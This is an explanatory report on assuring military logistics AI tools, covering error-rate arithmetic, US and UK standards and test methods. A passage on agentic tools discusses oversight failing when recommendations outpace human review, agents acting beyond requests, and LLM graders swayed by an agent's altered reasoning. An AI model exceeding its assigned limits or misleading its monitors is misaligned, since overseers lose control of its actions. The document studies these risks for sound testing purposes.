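# Relying on military logistics AI in emergencies and combat

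## Logistics tools that give fast, approximate answers

Military logistics is the work of keeping armed forces supplied, moving and in repair. It includes deciding when to replace a gearbox, how much fuel to send forward and by which road, and what to do when a port closes. Many of these decisions depend on data stored in separate places. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that a planner at Marine Corps Forces, Pacific (the headquarters for U.S. Marines in that region) has to query several databases and build a spreadsheet from the results to find out whether a deployed unit has what it needs, and that gathering the data can take several days.

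Software that helps with such decisions dates from the 1970s. Early versions followed rules that programmers wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data. Demand for the newer tools is strong because the older methods are falling short. The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapons, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the U.S. Congress. GAO (2026) testified in March that the department still could not keep its weapon systems at the level it aims for and had trouble supplying forces in contested areas.

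Nearly all of these tools are decision aids, which recommend or draft a decision but leave a person to make it. They produce approximate answers quickly, by estimation or search, with no guarantee that an answer is correct or the best available. Otherwise, the tools have less in common than the label "AI" suggests. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about "military AI" go wrong because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. The same problem arises when deciding whether to rely on a tool, because evidence that a failure forecast works has no bearing on whether a route planner does.

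### Four kinds of tool

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure forecast | Repair histories, sensor readings | A warning that a part is likely to fail | Maintainers |
| Repair answer | A mechanic's question, digitised technical manuals | A procedure, a manual passage or a part number | Mechanics and their supervisors |
| Supply or transport plan | Stocks, expected demand, vehicles, routes, delivery times | One or more courses of action, often with costs and risks | Logistics planners and commanders |
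| Damage map or allocation list | Pictures from satellites, aircraft or drones, reports from the ground | A map that grades damage, or a ranked list of places to send help | Disaster responders |

The U.S. Air Force's *PANDA* page describes two methods of forecasting failures. One analyses the failure history of a type of component, and the other analyses sensor data from the aircraft for signs that a component is degrading. Both produce a probability. If a well-calibrated model gives a pump a 20 percent chance of failing in the next 50 flying hours, about one in five pumps with such readings will fail in that time, but nobody can tell from the number which ones.

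Someone therefore has to choose the probability at which the software issues a warning, which means trading false alarms (warnings about sound parts) against missed faults (failing parts that draw no warning). In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 gearboxes, ten are close to failure, and a model flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the sound ones. Maintainers get about 59 warnings, about 50 of them for sound gearboxes, and one failing gearbox stays in service unnoticed. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but generally miss more faults. The historical data can also be skewed. Wood and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure may destroy the aircraft and its records together, so a model may have learned least about the worst failures.

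Answers to repair questions usually come from a large language model, software that generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow. Those words can differ from what the manual prescribes. A fluent answer that the source documents do not support is often called a hallucination. Developers reduce hallucinations by having the software find the relevant passage first and draw on it directly. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the U.S. Army did this with its AIAM repair assistant after an early version fabricated a good deal. The software can still retrieve a correct passage about the wrong variant of a radio.

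Supply and transport plans are hard to optimize because there are so many possibilities. One truck can visit 10 units in about 3.6 million different orders, and 20 units in about 2.4 × 10^18. Real plans must also account for more trucks, departure times and roads that may be under fire. Planning software commonly builds one workable plan, alters it, keeps the changes that improve it and stops when time runs out. Some methods can also calculate the most that the result could fall short of the best plan, but "best" here means best according to the figures and goals that people entered.

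Those figures are often forecasts themselves, so one approximation is based on another. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) advised the U.S. Air Force on stocking spare parts. They recommended using AI to analyse failures, but leaving the choice of which part goes from which depot to which base to the optimisation software that already handles it. They reasoned that once an analyst divides the failure records among all the depots and bases, too few remain in each group for an algorithm to learn anything useful.

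Damage maps depend on an image classifier, software that sorts pictures or parts of pictures into categories such as "intact" and "destroyed". The classifier can only use what the picture shows, and a photograph taken from directly overhead may show an intact roof above a collapsed ground floor. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a classifier trained on sharp images may do poorly on blurred ones, and one trained on European or winter scenes may fail in a desert. Their examples come from combat, but a flood or an earthquake can produce the same mismatch between training images and new ones. They add that classifiers sometimes give wrong answers high confidence scores, which makes the scores less useful as a warning. All of these errors carry over to an allocation list that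 ranks districts by mapped damage.

### What it means to rely on one

An approximate answer can be good enough to act on. Assurance is the evidence that a tool is good enough for a stated use under stated conditions. The conditions in which a tool has been shown to work are its operating envelope. They cover the equipment, data, terrain and tempo, and how long the software has been running.

Parcel delivery shows why the conditions in which a logistics tool works need to be stated. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that the U.S. military adapt the kind of scheduling software that FedEx, UPS and Amazon use. They are right that this software has proved itself at enormous scale, but it did so on ordinary roads, with current data on every vehicle and warehouse, and without enemy attacks. They acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or in contested areas, and they regard the lack of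 comparable military data as a bigger obstacle than the software. War also changes conditions after a tool has entered service. Wood and colleagues note that adversaries change circumstances in ways that no historical record contains, so a maintenance model may need retraining just when the force has the least time to do it.

A fallback is the manual or simpler method that people use when the tool is wrong, unavailable or switched off. It needs people who still know how to carry it out. Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for materiel readiness, said in May 2026 that the department's depots and factories lacked the workforce to do their planned work (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*). Such a shortage makes software attractive, but it also leaves fewer people who can carry out the fallback.

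Dual use means using one tool, model or dataset for both civil and military ends, or for both supply and attack. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI command software, is an example of the second kind. It began in intelligence work and became known for speeding up target selection. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief was listing logistics, supply chains and force readiness among its newer uses. Assurance for the software's earlier uses does not carry over to these, because the stated use has changed.

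### Three faults that look alike

If a supply plan leaves a battalion without fuel on its third day in the field, the commander can't tell from the shortage alone what went wrong. The battalion may have overstated its stocks in its report, so the software calculated correctly from a wrong number. The report may have been accurate, but the model may have underestimated how much fuel the vehicles would burn. Or the plan may have been sound for that morning's movement orders, but an officer used it after the orders had changed.

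Wrong input data is a familiar problem in military logistics. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the U.S. Army's routine reports on stocks and consumption have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Data can also be missing. They describe a scheduling tool that finds two available aircraft and pilots for a mission, but the squadron holds the record of whether those pilots are qualified to fire the missile the mission requires. Unless someone calls to ask, the plan may look complete but be impossible to fly.

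Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count both unrepresentative training data and faulty operational data as "data failures". Separating them seems more useful for someone deciding whether to rely on a tool. A clerk can correct a faulty stock report the same evening, but a model trained on the wrong examples will give wrong outputs even from correct reports until its developers retrain it. That problem belongs with other model errors, such as fabricated answers and poor forecasts. They say that tools to detect such errors automatically, or to warn operators when an output is likely to be wrong, generally do not exist yet.

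When people misuse a correct output, the fault lies with them and their procedures. The best-known cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Officers learn to double-check what they hear, but they may stop if they believe the software has already cross-checked everything. People can also trust the software too little. A mechanic who has opened 40 sound gearboxes because of false alarms may well ignore the next warning, even if it is correct. People can also use an output for a purpose it doesn't suit. In a war of attrition, as Wood and colleagues observe, commanders may give some vehicles only the barest maintenance because they expect to lose them soon. A maintenance schedule suited to a fleet with decades of service ahead would then waste scarce labour.

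Errors in the data, the model and the person's decision have different remedies, so an investigator needs a record of what went into the tool, what came out and what the person then did. Without a record of the inputs, the investigator can easily mistake an error caused by a stale stock report for a fault in the model.

### How far the tools had spread by late 2026

PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, is the clearest fielded example of a tool that forecasts failures, and the U.S. Air Force has made it the service's official system for predictive maintenance. Hardin reported in *Rapid Sustainment Office's Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* in May 2023 that PANDA had reached the maintainers of 16 types of aircraft and routinely generated over 30,000 recommendations and alerts. Hardin wrote for the office that runs the program, and his article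 doesn't give the period in which those alerts accumulated or the share that proved right.

By the time of GAO's 2022 review, the U.S. Army had monitoring sensors on all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters and 65 percent of its Chinooks, as Airforce Technology relayed. But GAO also found that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts and mostly lacked measures of whether forecasting worked. GAO made 16 recommendations, and its tracker, with updates to January 2026, lists nine as carried out. All four services have named an office to lead predictive maintenance, and three have written a plan. Six of the eight recommendations on setting measures and monitoring results remain open, and only the Navy has completed both of its recommendations in this group. The Army expected its first formal predictive maintenance programs in fiscal year 2027.

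Supply tools are at more varied stages of use. Kelleher said Monument, which estimates how much a given purchase of parts would improve readiness, is already used in Pentagon budget discussions. The Army's 8th Theater Sustainment Command, which supplies forces in the Pacific, uses AI to analyse demand and decide what to stock forward, its commander said in Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026), but he gave no measurements. A handful of Marine units use Manifest, a planning platform from the company Tagup with data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts. Manifest was still on trial for the whole Pacific theatre in August 2026, with the command testing whether it could produce comparable courses of action within hours.

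AIAM was also a pilot in October 2026, with between 200 and 250 manuals digitised out of thousands, and its managers said they meant to move towards forecasting failures. Other projects were further from use. The Pentagon was still developing a tool to find suppliers for scarce parts. ExecutiveGov (2026) listed VALOR, a supplier-risk tool, among concepts pitched in January by staff at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for all the services. In October the agency's chief information officer described efforts to agree on a single authoritative source of data and standardise processes, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* discusses software that would predict the decline of a port and reroute ships around it, but only as something AI could do.

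Almost all of this evidence is American. Shephard's *How deepening AI usage can boost efficiency and maximise effects for forces* mentions a British company that helped the UK Ministry of Defence bring AI into procurement decisions, a task quite different from supplying troops. The foreign systems that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, mostly support targeting. Armies elsewhere may use logistics tools widely without publishing much about them.

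### How a supply tool can cost lives

Wood and colleagues write that equipment failure in war can decide whether people live. A missed fault in a helicopter's gearbox is a clear example. Army and Navy officials told GAO of cases in which predictive maintenance had possibly prevented accidents on the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter. But where crews have given up an inspection because they trust the forecast, there is one fewer check to catch a fault it misses. False alarms can also do harm if they ground aircraft needed to carry the wounded. A poor plan can leave an artillery battery without ammunition or send drivers down a road under fire, and a poor damage map can send a rescue team to the wrong street while people remain trapped on another.

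Air, a software company, says its platform cut the planning of fuel resupply from 36 hours to about one in an Army-led exercise. ExecutiveBiz's *Air, ARA Partner on Battlefield Fuel Data Delivery* (2026) repeats the figure without independent confirmation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see an opportunity for staff to use some of the saved time to check the plan, but they also warn that leaders may conclude that the decision needs less time and fewer people. Errors would then reach the field sooner, with fewer people having had a chance to catch them.

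Savings carry a similar risk. Tagup says that Manifest reduced purchasing costs by 25 percent and the quantity of materiel handled by 30 percent in Marine medical logistics, with no loss of readiness. Those figures may be accurate, but peacetime consumption is weak evidence of whether the smaller stock would be enough for wartime casualties. Certain weapon parts also take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, so a forecast that underestimates wartime demand for one of them may cause harm long before anyone can replace the missing stock.

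## Setting the required standard and testing against it

Anyone who approves a logistics tool has to decide how often it may be wrong, and no single error rate suits every use. If a tool recommends the wrong tyre for a truck, the mechanic notices when it won't fit and makes a second trip to the storeroom. If it gives the wrong torque for a bolt in a helicopter's rotor, the error may go unnoticed until the bolt fails in flight. So the permitted rate depends on how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether anyone would notice in time. It also depends on how much harm a delay would do, because a unit may run out of fuel while waiting for a more careful answer.

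### What the time saved is worth

Suppose a planning tool answers in 10 minutes and is wrong 5 percent of the time, while the staff take 6 hours and are wrong 1 percent of the time. To compare them, express the harm of a wrong answer in hours of delay and call it C. If C is 50, a wrong answer does as much damage as making the unit wait 50 hours. The average cost of each method, in hours, is then:

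- Tool: 1/6 + 0.05 × C
- Staff: 6 + 0.01 × C

The tool is the better choice if 0.04 × C is less than 5.83, so C must be below about 146 hours, or six days. If a company gets the wrong rations and a second truck can bring the right ones the next day, C is probably below that limit, and the tool is then the better choice even though it makes five times as many mistakes. If a battalion is left without fuel in the middle of an attack, C could easily be above the limit.

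The calculation assumes that every hour of waiting does the same harm, which is often false. If the convoy leaves tomorrow morning whatever happens, waiting six hours for the staff does no harm, and using the tool only adds errors. If it leaves in two hours, the staff's answer comes too late to use. The calculation also assumes that the tool and the staff face the same kinds of question and that their mistakes do equal harm. A tool might order ten times too much fuel, which a clerk would probably query, or make a small, plausible mistake that everyone misses. And because C is an average, a rare disaster can go unnoticed among many trivial errors.

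Rearranging the sum gives the tool's maximum permitted error rate, which is the staff's rate plus the hours saved divided by C. If a wrong answer loses 1,000 hours, the tool may err about 1.6 percent of the time, and if it loses 10,000 hours, about 1.06 percent. As the loss grows, the permitted rate falls towards the staff's 1 percent but never below it.

C also grows the longer an error goes unnoticed. If someone spots a bad plan before the trucks leave, the staff redo it by hand and the loss is 6 hours. If people act on the plan instead, and each hour of doing so is as harmful as an hour of waiting, the plan could stay in force for about 140 hours before the tool lost its advantage. If each hour does ten times as much harm, the limit is 14 hours. A driver's radio call from an empty depot might reveal the error within that time, but a monthly stock count would not.

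Checking the tool's answer before anyone acts on it can change the comparison with staff more than making the tool faster would. Suppose a 30-minute check catches 60 percent of the tool's errors, and the staff correctly redo the plans that fail. The tool then takes about 51 minutes on average and 2 percent of its plans still contain errors, which raises the break-even point from 146 hours lost per error to about 515. If the check caught 80 percent, the tool would let through no more errors than the staff and would be better however many hours an error lost. These figures favor the tool somewhat because only its plans are checked. If the same 60 percent check covers the staff's plans too, the break-even point is about 356 hours. All these catch rates are guesses until someone measures how many errors reviewers catch.

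### A ceiling for harm that nobody can undo

Hours of delay are a poor way to measure harm such as death. The U.S. military has a separate method for harm of that kind in MIL-STD-882E, its 2012 system safety standard. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the resulting accident would be and how probable it is over the life of an item such as an aircraft.

| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
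|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. The percentages in the standard are examples, and a program can set its own. The higher the rating, the more senior the official who has to accept the risk.

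The matrix gives probabilities for accidents, so an analyst has to work back from them to a rate of wrong answers. A repair assistant might answer 2,000 safety-related questions over the life of one helicopter. If mechanics and inspectors miss one wrong answer in ten, and one in 50 of those they miss causes a fatal crash, each wrong answer has a 1 in 500 chance of causing one. An assistant that errs 1 percent of the time would give 20 wrong answers, and the chance of a fatal crash would be about 4 percent. The matrix classifies that as "probable" and "catastrophic", so the risk is high.

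To bring the crash into the "remote" band, the assistant would have to get fewer than one in 4,000 answers wrong (0.025 percent). If the unit improved its inspections so that they missed only one wrong answer in 100, an error rate of 0.25 percent would be enough. But even a remote chance of a catastrophe counts as a serious risk. To lower the risk to "medium" through accuracy alone, with the original inspections, the assistant would have to make fewer than one error in four million answers, and no practical test could show that.

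Using the matrix this way is difficult for software. MIL-STD-882E cautions that the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate and that past records are a poor basis for it. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control, which it combines with severity to set how much analysis and testing developers must do. Software that only informs a person's decision needs much less than software that acts by itself. That seems too lenient for a decision aid, because if a tired officer approves every recommendation, the tool has almost as much control as if it acted alone. Working back from accidents to errors at least forces the analyst to state how many mistakes people are expected to catch.

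### The British comparison

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, explicitly covers decision support for logistics planning. It requires confidence in a system to be in proportion to the reliance people place on it, but the ministry chose not to provide a scale of dependability. Teams must define performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the tool, then demonstrate that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

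Where AI replaces or supplements an existing method, the team must also consider whether that method's performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may aim to show that the new tool is "Globally At Least Equivalent". In the planning example, the tool errs five times as often as the staff but answers 36 times as fast. It isn't clear whether that counts as equivalent, because the passage on targets doesn't explain how to weigh speed against errors. The comparison also requires knowing the existing method's error rate. This baseline will probably often be missing, since GAO found that the U.S. services mostly had no measures of whether their maintenance forecasts worked.

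The UK Ministry of Defence's risk ratings, like those in the American standard, combine the likelihood of harm with its impact, but they cover "ethical risk", which includes psychological harm and discrimination as well as injury. A critical risk goes to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A major risk goes to defence-wide oversight, while moderate and minor risks stay with the service or other organisation that runs the project. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

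The level of approval depends on residual risk, the risk that remains when all the controls work as intended. For a decision aid, the main control is often the person who checks its output. When assessors assume that this person catches the errors, the residual risk looks small, and a low-level authority may approve the tool based on checks that nobody has tested. MIL-STD-882E has a similar weakness in how it treats software that only informs a decision.

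Neither scheme's ratings include the harm done while people wait. JSP 936 comes closer, because it asks for a judgement on the balance of risk between AI and existing technology. An organisation that used only the risk ratings could reject a tool for its errors and fail to count the convoys that left without a plan.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how British teams apply all this. The ministry's cover note calls many of the requirements an "aiming point", because the supporting tools were still in development in 2024. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool that the ministry's research laboratory helped create. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon regards as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

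### How many cases a test needs

Once there is a required error rate, testers need to know how many cases would show that a tool meets it. Suppose the tool's true error rate is p. The chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Testers usually want that chance to be no more than 5 percent, so that a tool this bad would rarely pass. Solving for n gives:

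n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small error rates, n is roughly 3 divided by p.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.025% | 11,982 |

A tool that answers 299 independent cases without an error has shown an error rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. This means that a tool with an error rate of 1 percent or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95 percent chance that the tool is good enough.

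Even a good tool is likely to fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted maximum, has about a 78 percent chance of making at least one error in 299 cases and failing. Testers can plan from the start to allow errors, but they then need 473 cases to allow one and 628 to allow two. They can't decide to overlook the first error after seeing it. A tool that isn't good enough will also eventually pass by chance if the supplier keeps resubmitting it. With a true error rate of 1 percent and fresh cases each time, the tool has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

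Each case also needs a correct answer to compare with the tool's. If each answer takes 6 hours of staff time, 299 cases take 1,794 hours, or about 45 weeks for one person. A force that needs the tool next month will probably accept fewer cases and watch the tool more closely after release. If the staff make mistakes 1 percent of the time, about three of their 299 answers will be wrong, and a perfect tool would appear to fail. Having two people work separately on each case would catch most of these mistakes but would double the work.

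When testing failure forecasts, the number of failing parts matters more than the total number of parts. To show that a model misses fewer than 1 percent of failing gearboxes, testers need 299 gearboxes that were failing, and the model must have flagged all of them. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 described earlier had only ten. If a model flagged all ten, testers could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 26 percent. That is weak evidence for granting maintenance credit, which is formal permission to drop an inspection because a monitoring system is trusted to replace it.

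### When 299 cases are worth fewer

The formula works only if each case is drawn independently from the situations in which people will use the tool. Suppose testers collect 300 supply requests, 30 from each of ten battalions. Requests from one battalion tend to be similar, since the same clerk writes them about the same vehicles. If the tool can handle one, it can probably handle the rest, so the thirtieth adds much less evidence than the first.

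To estimate the loss roughly, testers can use a rule of thumb from survey statistics and divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 30 requests per battalion and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 cases are worth about 44 independent ones. An error-free result then shows only that the error rate is below about 6.6 percent, not below 1 percent as the testers thought. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI that works in several steps. When errors are correlated, the estimated error rate may still be usable, but the uncertainty around it looks smaller than it is.

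Unrepresentative cases are worse, because adding more of them doesn't help. If a tool never errs in Europe but errs 20 percent of the time in the Pacific, where it does a tenth of its work, its overall error rate is 2 percent. A test that uses only European cases will find no errors, whether it has 299 cases or 30,000. An overall average can also hide bad results in one theatre behind good results in another. If a commander needs to know that the error rate is below 1 percent in each of four theatres, the testers need 299 error-free cases from each, or 1,196 in all.

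### Whose test data

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational tests of AI, which involve real users in realistic conditions, and tests of whether a system can survive attack. It sets no required error rate or minimum number of cases. Each program sets the scope of its tests according to the risk to the mission, so it still has to do the arithmetic above.

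Much of the manual concerns data, which it divides into four kinds of dataset. Developers use the training set to build the model, and nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance. They use the validation set, which comes from the same population, to check how well the model is learning and to adjust its settings. When learning is complete, developers and testers use a shared test set to find out what the model can and can't do. The fourth is an independent test set that has no items in common with the other three and that the developers never see.

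Withholding the independent test set deals with the lucky supplier, and with the more ordinary problem of developers fitting the tool to the test. Developers who can see the test cases will fix whatever the tool gets wrong on them. That improves the tool, but after a few rounds a perfect score shows only that it can handle those cases. The US Department of Defense therefore has test organisations hold the independent data in reserve, with help from a "trusted agent" whom the program manager and the testers set up together. The set must represent real operations, include conditions that the training data lacked, and allow for erroneous inputs, such as a stock report with a digit missing. Testers are supposed to enlarge it over time.

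The training set and the independent test set can have no items in common and still not be independent. For example, sensor readings from the same gearbox on two consecutive flights are separate items but provide almost the same evidence. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model has in effect already been trained on the answer. Testers can avoid this by splitting the data by aircraft, unit or disaster, so that all data from one source goes into the same set.

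The independent set may contain real data, synthetic data or both. Testers may have to use synthetic data for rare failures, because a fleet provides so few failing gearboxes. But synthetic failures reflect what their designers already know about how parts fail, so a model may recognise all 299 of them and still miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to simulate.

Programs must also report accuracy, precision and recall, and the gearbox example shows why accuracy isn't enough. Of the 1,000 gearboxes, ten were failing, and the model flagged nine of them along with about 50 sound ones. Its accuracy, the share of all gearboxes it classified correctly, is about 95 percent, but a model that never issued a warning would score 99 percent. Precision, the share of warnings that are right, falls with false alarms and is about 15 percent here. Recall, the share of failing parts that drew a warning,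 falls with missed faults. It is 90 percent for this model and would be zero for the one that never warned.

### Testing the tool together with its users

A wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it, so the error rate that matters most is that of the decisions people make with the software. Suppose that users catch half the errors of a tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time, but also reject 1 percent of its correct answers and do something worse instead. The resulting decisions are wrong about 3.5 percent of the time. Finding that figure requires testing the software together with its users, because a laboratory test of the software alone would give 5 percent.

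The US Department of Defense therefore requires operational testers to evaluate people and software together. Testers must assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour throughout its operating envelope, and what happens when it leaves that envelope. They must also check whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time, and whether their instructions are good enough. Other measures include response time, how much work the system can handle and how often it does things nobody asked for.

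For a supply planner, such a test might give a real logistics staff a day's worth of requests, some with stale data, and compare their orders with those of a staff working by hand. This would test the numbers in the break-even calculation directly, but it would be slow. If each staff handles ten requests a day, 299 requests take 30 days, and requests handled by the same staff are correlated for the reasons above. Testers will probably need a large test of the software and a smaller one with users, whose results will be less certain.

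### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Failure forecasts and damage classifiers usually work this way. The US Department of Defense excluded generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward) and "other advanced types of AI" from it until test procedures for them mature. A repair assistant such as AIAM, which relies on a language model, is therefore excluded. The manual still lists hallucinations among what test plans must account for.

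The four datasets also don't fit many route planners well. Software that searches for a good plan may not have learned from examples, in which case it has no training set to keep separate from the test set. Testers still need cases that the developers haven't seen, because a search method may work better on the problems its designers tried than on others.

The department promised to update the manual but gave no date, so a test officer should check for a later change before treating the 2024 exclusion as current. Other documents fill part of the gap. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued guidance in 2024 on testing AI whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that programs start from explicit claims about a system and collect all the evidence for each, from the origin of the training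 data to cybersecurity test reports. That approach could in principle work for a language model as well as for a failure forecast. A program could claim, for instance, that a repair assistant cites the correct manual for the vehicle in at least 99 percent of answers, though it would still need a way to check those answers.

Britain's JSP 936 excludes common office software where the resulting risk is low, but it expressly covers reinforcement learning for command and control, and language models in applications such as human resources. So British teams have a rule that applies to these tools, while the American manual's more detailed test procedures do not.

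### Gaps in the rules for buying software

Test guidance is useful only if the office buying the software finds it and puts it in the plan. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying custom software. They followed two invented programs through the planning phase, one that uses machine learning to recommend targets and a conventional one that finds fuel-efficient flight routes. At each step they checked whether the rules gave the program office directions it could act on, and rated the guidance explicit, partial or absent.

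For the targeting program, they rated the guidance explicit on testing and partial on the other four subjects: data, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after release, and human oversight. For example, no rule requires the plan to specify how good the labels on training examples must be, and none sets how far performance may decline before the model needs retraining. An office might therefore test a failure forecast properly and release it with no agreed point at which the test result stops applying.

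Even the good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, because the pathway's core documents barely cover performance that varies between runs. An office that doesn't know about that guidance may fall back on tests designed for software that always gives the same output. Lugo and Davis's list of documents that acquisition staff may need as of November 2025 omits DoD Manual 5000.101, which had been in force for 11 months. The omission makes their survey less complete, but it also lends some support to their complaint that the guidance is scattered.

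One person did all the rating, so we don't know whether another expert would have agreed. Because the programs are fictional and the analysis stops at planning, it can't show whether real offices fill the gaps themselves or whether the gaps lead to worse tools. The conclusion that the rules suit conventional software also may not fully apply to logistics. The analysis assumes that the flight planner uses official data with known owners and regular updates. A supply planner that depends on the U.S. Army's stock reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, lacks that advantage.

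Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway, in which plans would have to state the origin and quality of the data and what would trigger retraining or withdrawing a model. According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI, so AI projects inherit assumptions designed for hardware.

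### Software that acts in many steps

The test arithmetic assumes that the tool stays the same between cases. That assumption is weakest for agentic AI, which pursues a goal through a series of steps and chooses which data to consult and which other software to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a program called Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. The program will use such agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

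Richard and colleagues asked what existing test methods could establish about systems of this kind. They screened 26 documents, mostly official publications and reports, and extracted 240 testing practices. They inferred from the descriptions that the practices depend on eight assumptions about what is being tested, and argue that agentic AI weakens all of them. The table applies their argument to supply, drawing partly on their scenarios.

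| What testers assume | How an agentic supply tool could weaken it |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Moving a repair unit and removing the unit that screens an attack both look like "reassignments", so a tester may sample only one |
| They know the inputs in advance | The tool decides while running which stock systems to query |
| The connected systems stay the same | New units and databases join after approval |
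| Repeated trials are independent and alike | A small early difference carries through later steps, and two staffs get different plans from the same data |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the software | The tool's memory of earlier sessions changes its behaviour with no new version |
| The objective stays fixed | A sensible change of priorities looks the same from outside as a misreading of the commander's intent |
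| Parts that work separately will work together | A supply plan and a strike plan are each sound but assume different dates |
| A person can understand the tool and step in | Recommendations arrive faster than officers can examine them |

Small error rates can add up over many steps. If a tool takes ten steps, errs on 1 percent of them independently, and any error spoils the plan, nearly 10 percent of its plans will be wrong, even though tests of the individual steps would look reassuring. In reality, each step uses the output of the one before, so errors aren't independent. The true figure could be higher or lower, and testers have to measure it on complete plans.

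Richard and colleagues advise using language models to grade results for exploration and for deciding what to examine first, rather than for certification. In one experiment they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 percent. A language model would save time, but because the tool's own explanation can sway it, it is a poor substitute for 6 hours of a planner's time.

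Richard and colleagues rely mostly on inference. They ran no tests of their own, and most of the literature they used predates the deployment of agentic AI. Their source documents are public and come mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programs may already have solved some of these problems. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, chosen through personal contacts. They exclude older machine learning and language models that answer one question at a time, and therefore most of the failure forecasts and repair assistants now in service. Some of the assumptions look doubtful for those tools as well. For example, evidence about a failure forecast goes out of date as the fleet ages, even if nobody changes the software.

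Richard and colleagues think that testers of agentic tools can still support narrow claims if the methods mature, even where the evidence can't support a broad claim that the system is reliable. One such claim might be that a tool proposes fuel deliveries for one brigade, reads only three named databases and can't issue an order. Separate software could block any action outside those limits. Testers would run the same requests many times, report how much the plans differ, and examine the tool's steps as well as the final plan. The approval would name the person responsible for the remaining uncertainty and the events that would end the approval, such as the connection of a fourth database.

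## Relying on failure forecasts and repair answers in maintenance

Failing parts are rare, so most warnings from a failure forecast can be false even when the model is good. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 gearboxes, a model that caught 90 percent of failures and had a 5 percent false-alarm rate raised about 59 warnings. Only nine were right, and the model missed one failing gearbox.

A flagged gearbox therefore has about a 15 percent chance of failing soon, up from 1 percent before the warning, so it is worth inspecting. For a gearbox that isn't flagged, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

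These percentages depend on the fleet as well as the model. If 100 of the 1,000 gearboxes were close to failure, the same model would flag 90 of them and 45 sound ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be right. If only one gearbox were close to failure, about 2 percent would be right. If a supplier tests the model on equal numbers of faulty and sound gearboxes, about 95 percent of its warnings will be right, but that share will be much lower in a fleet with few faulty gearboxes.

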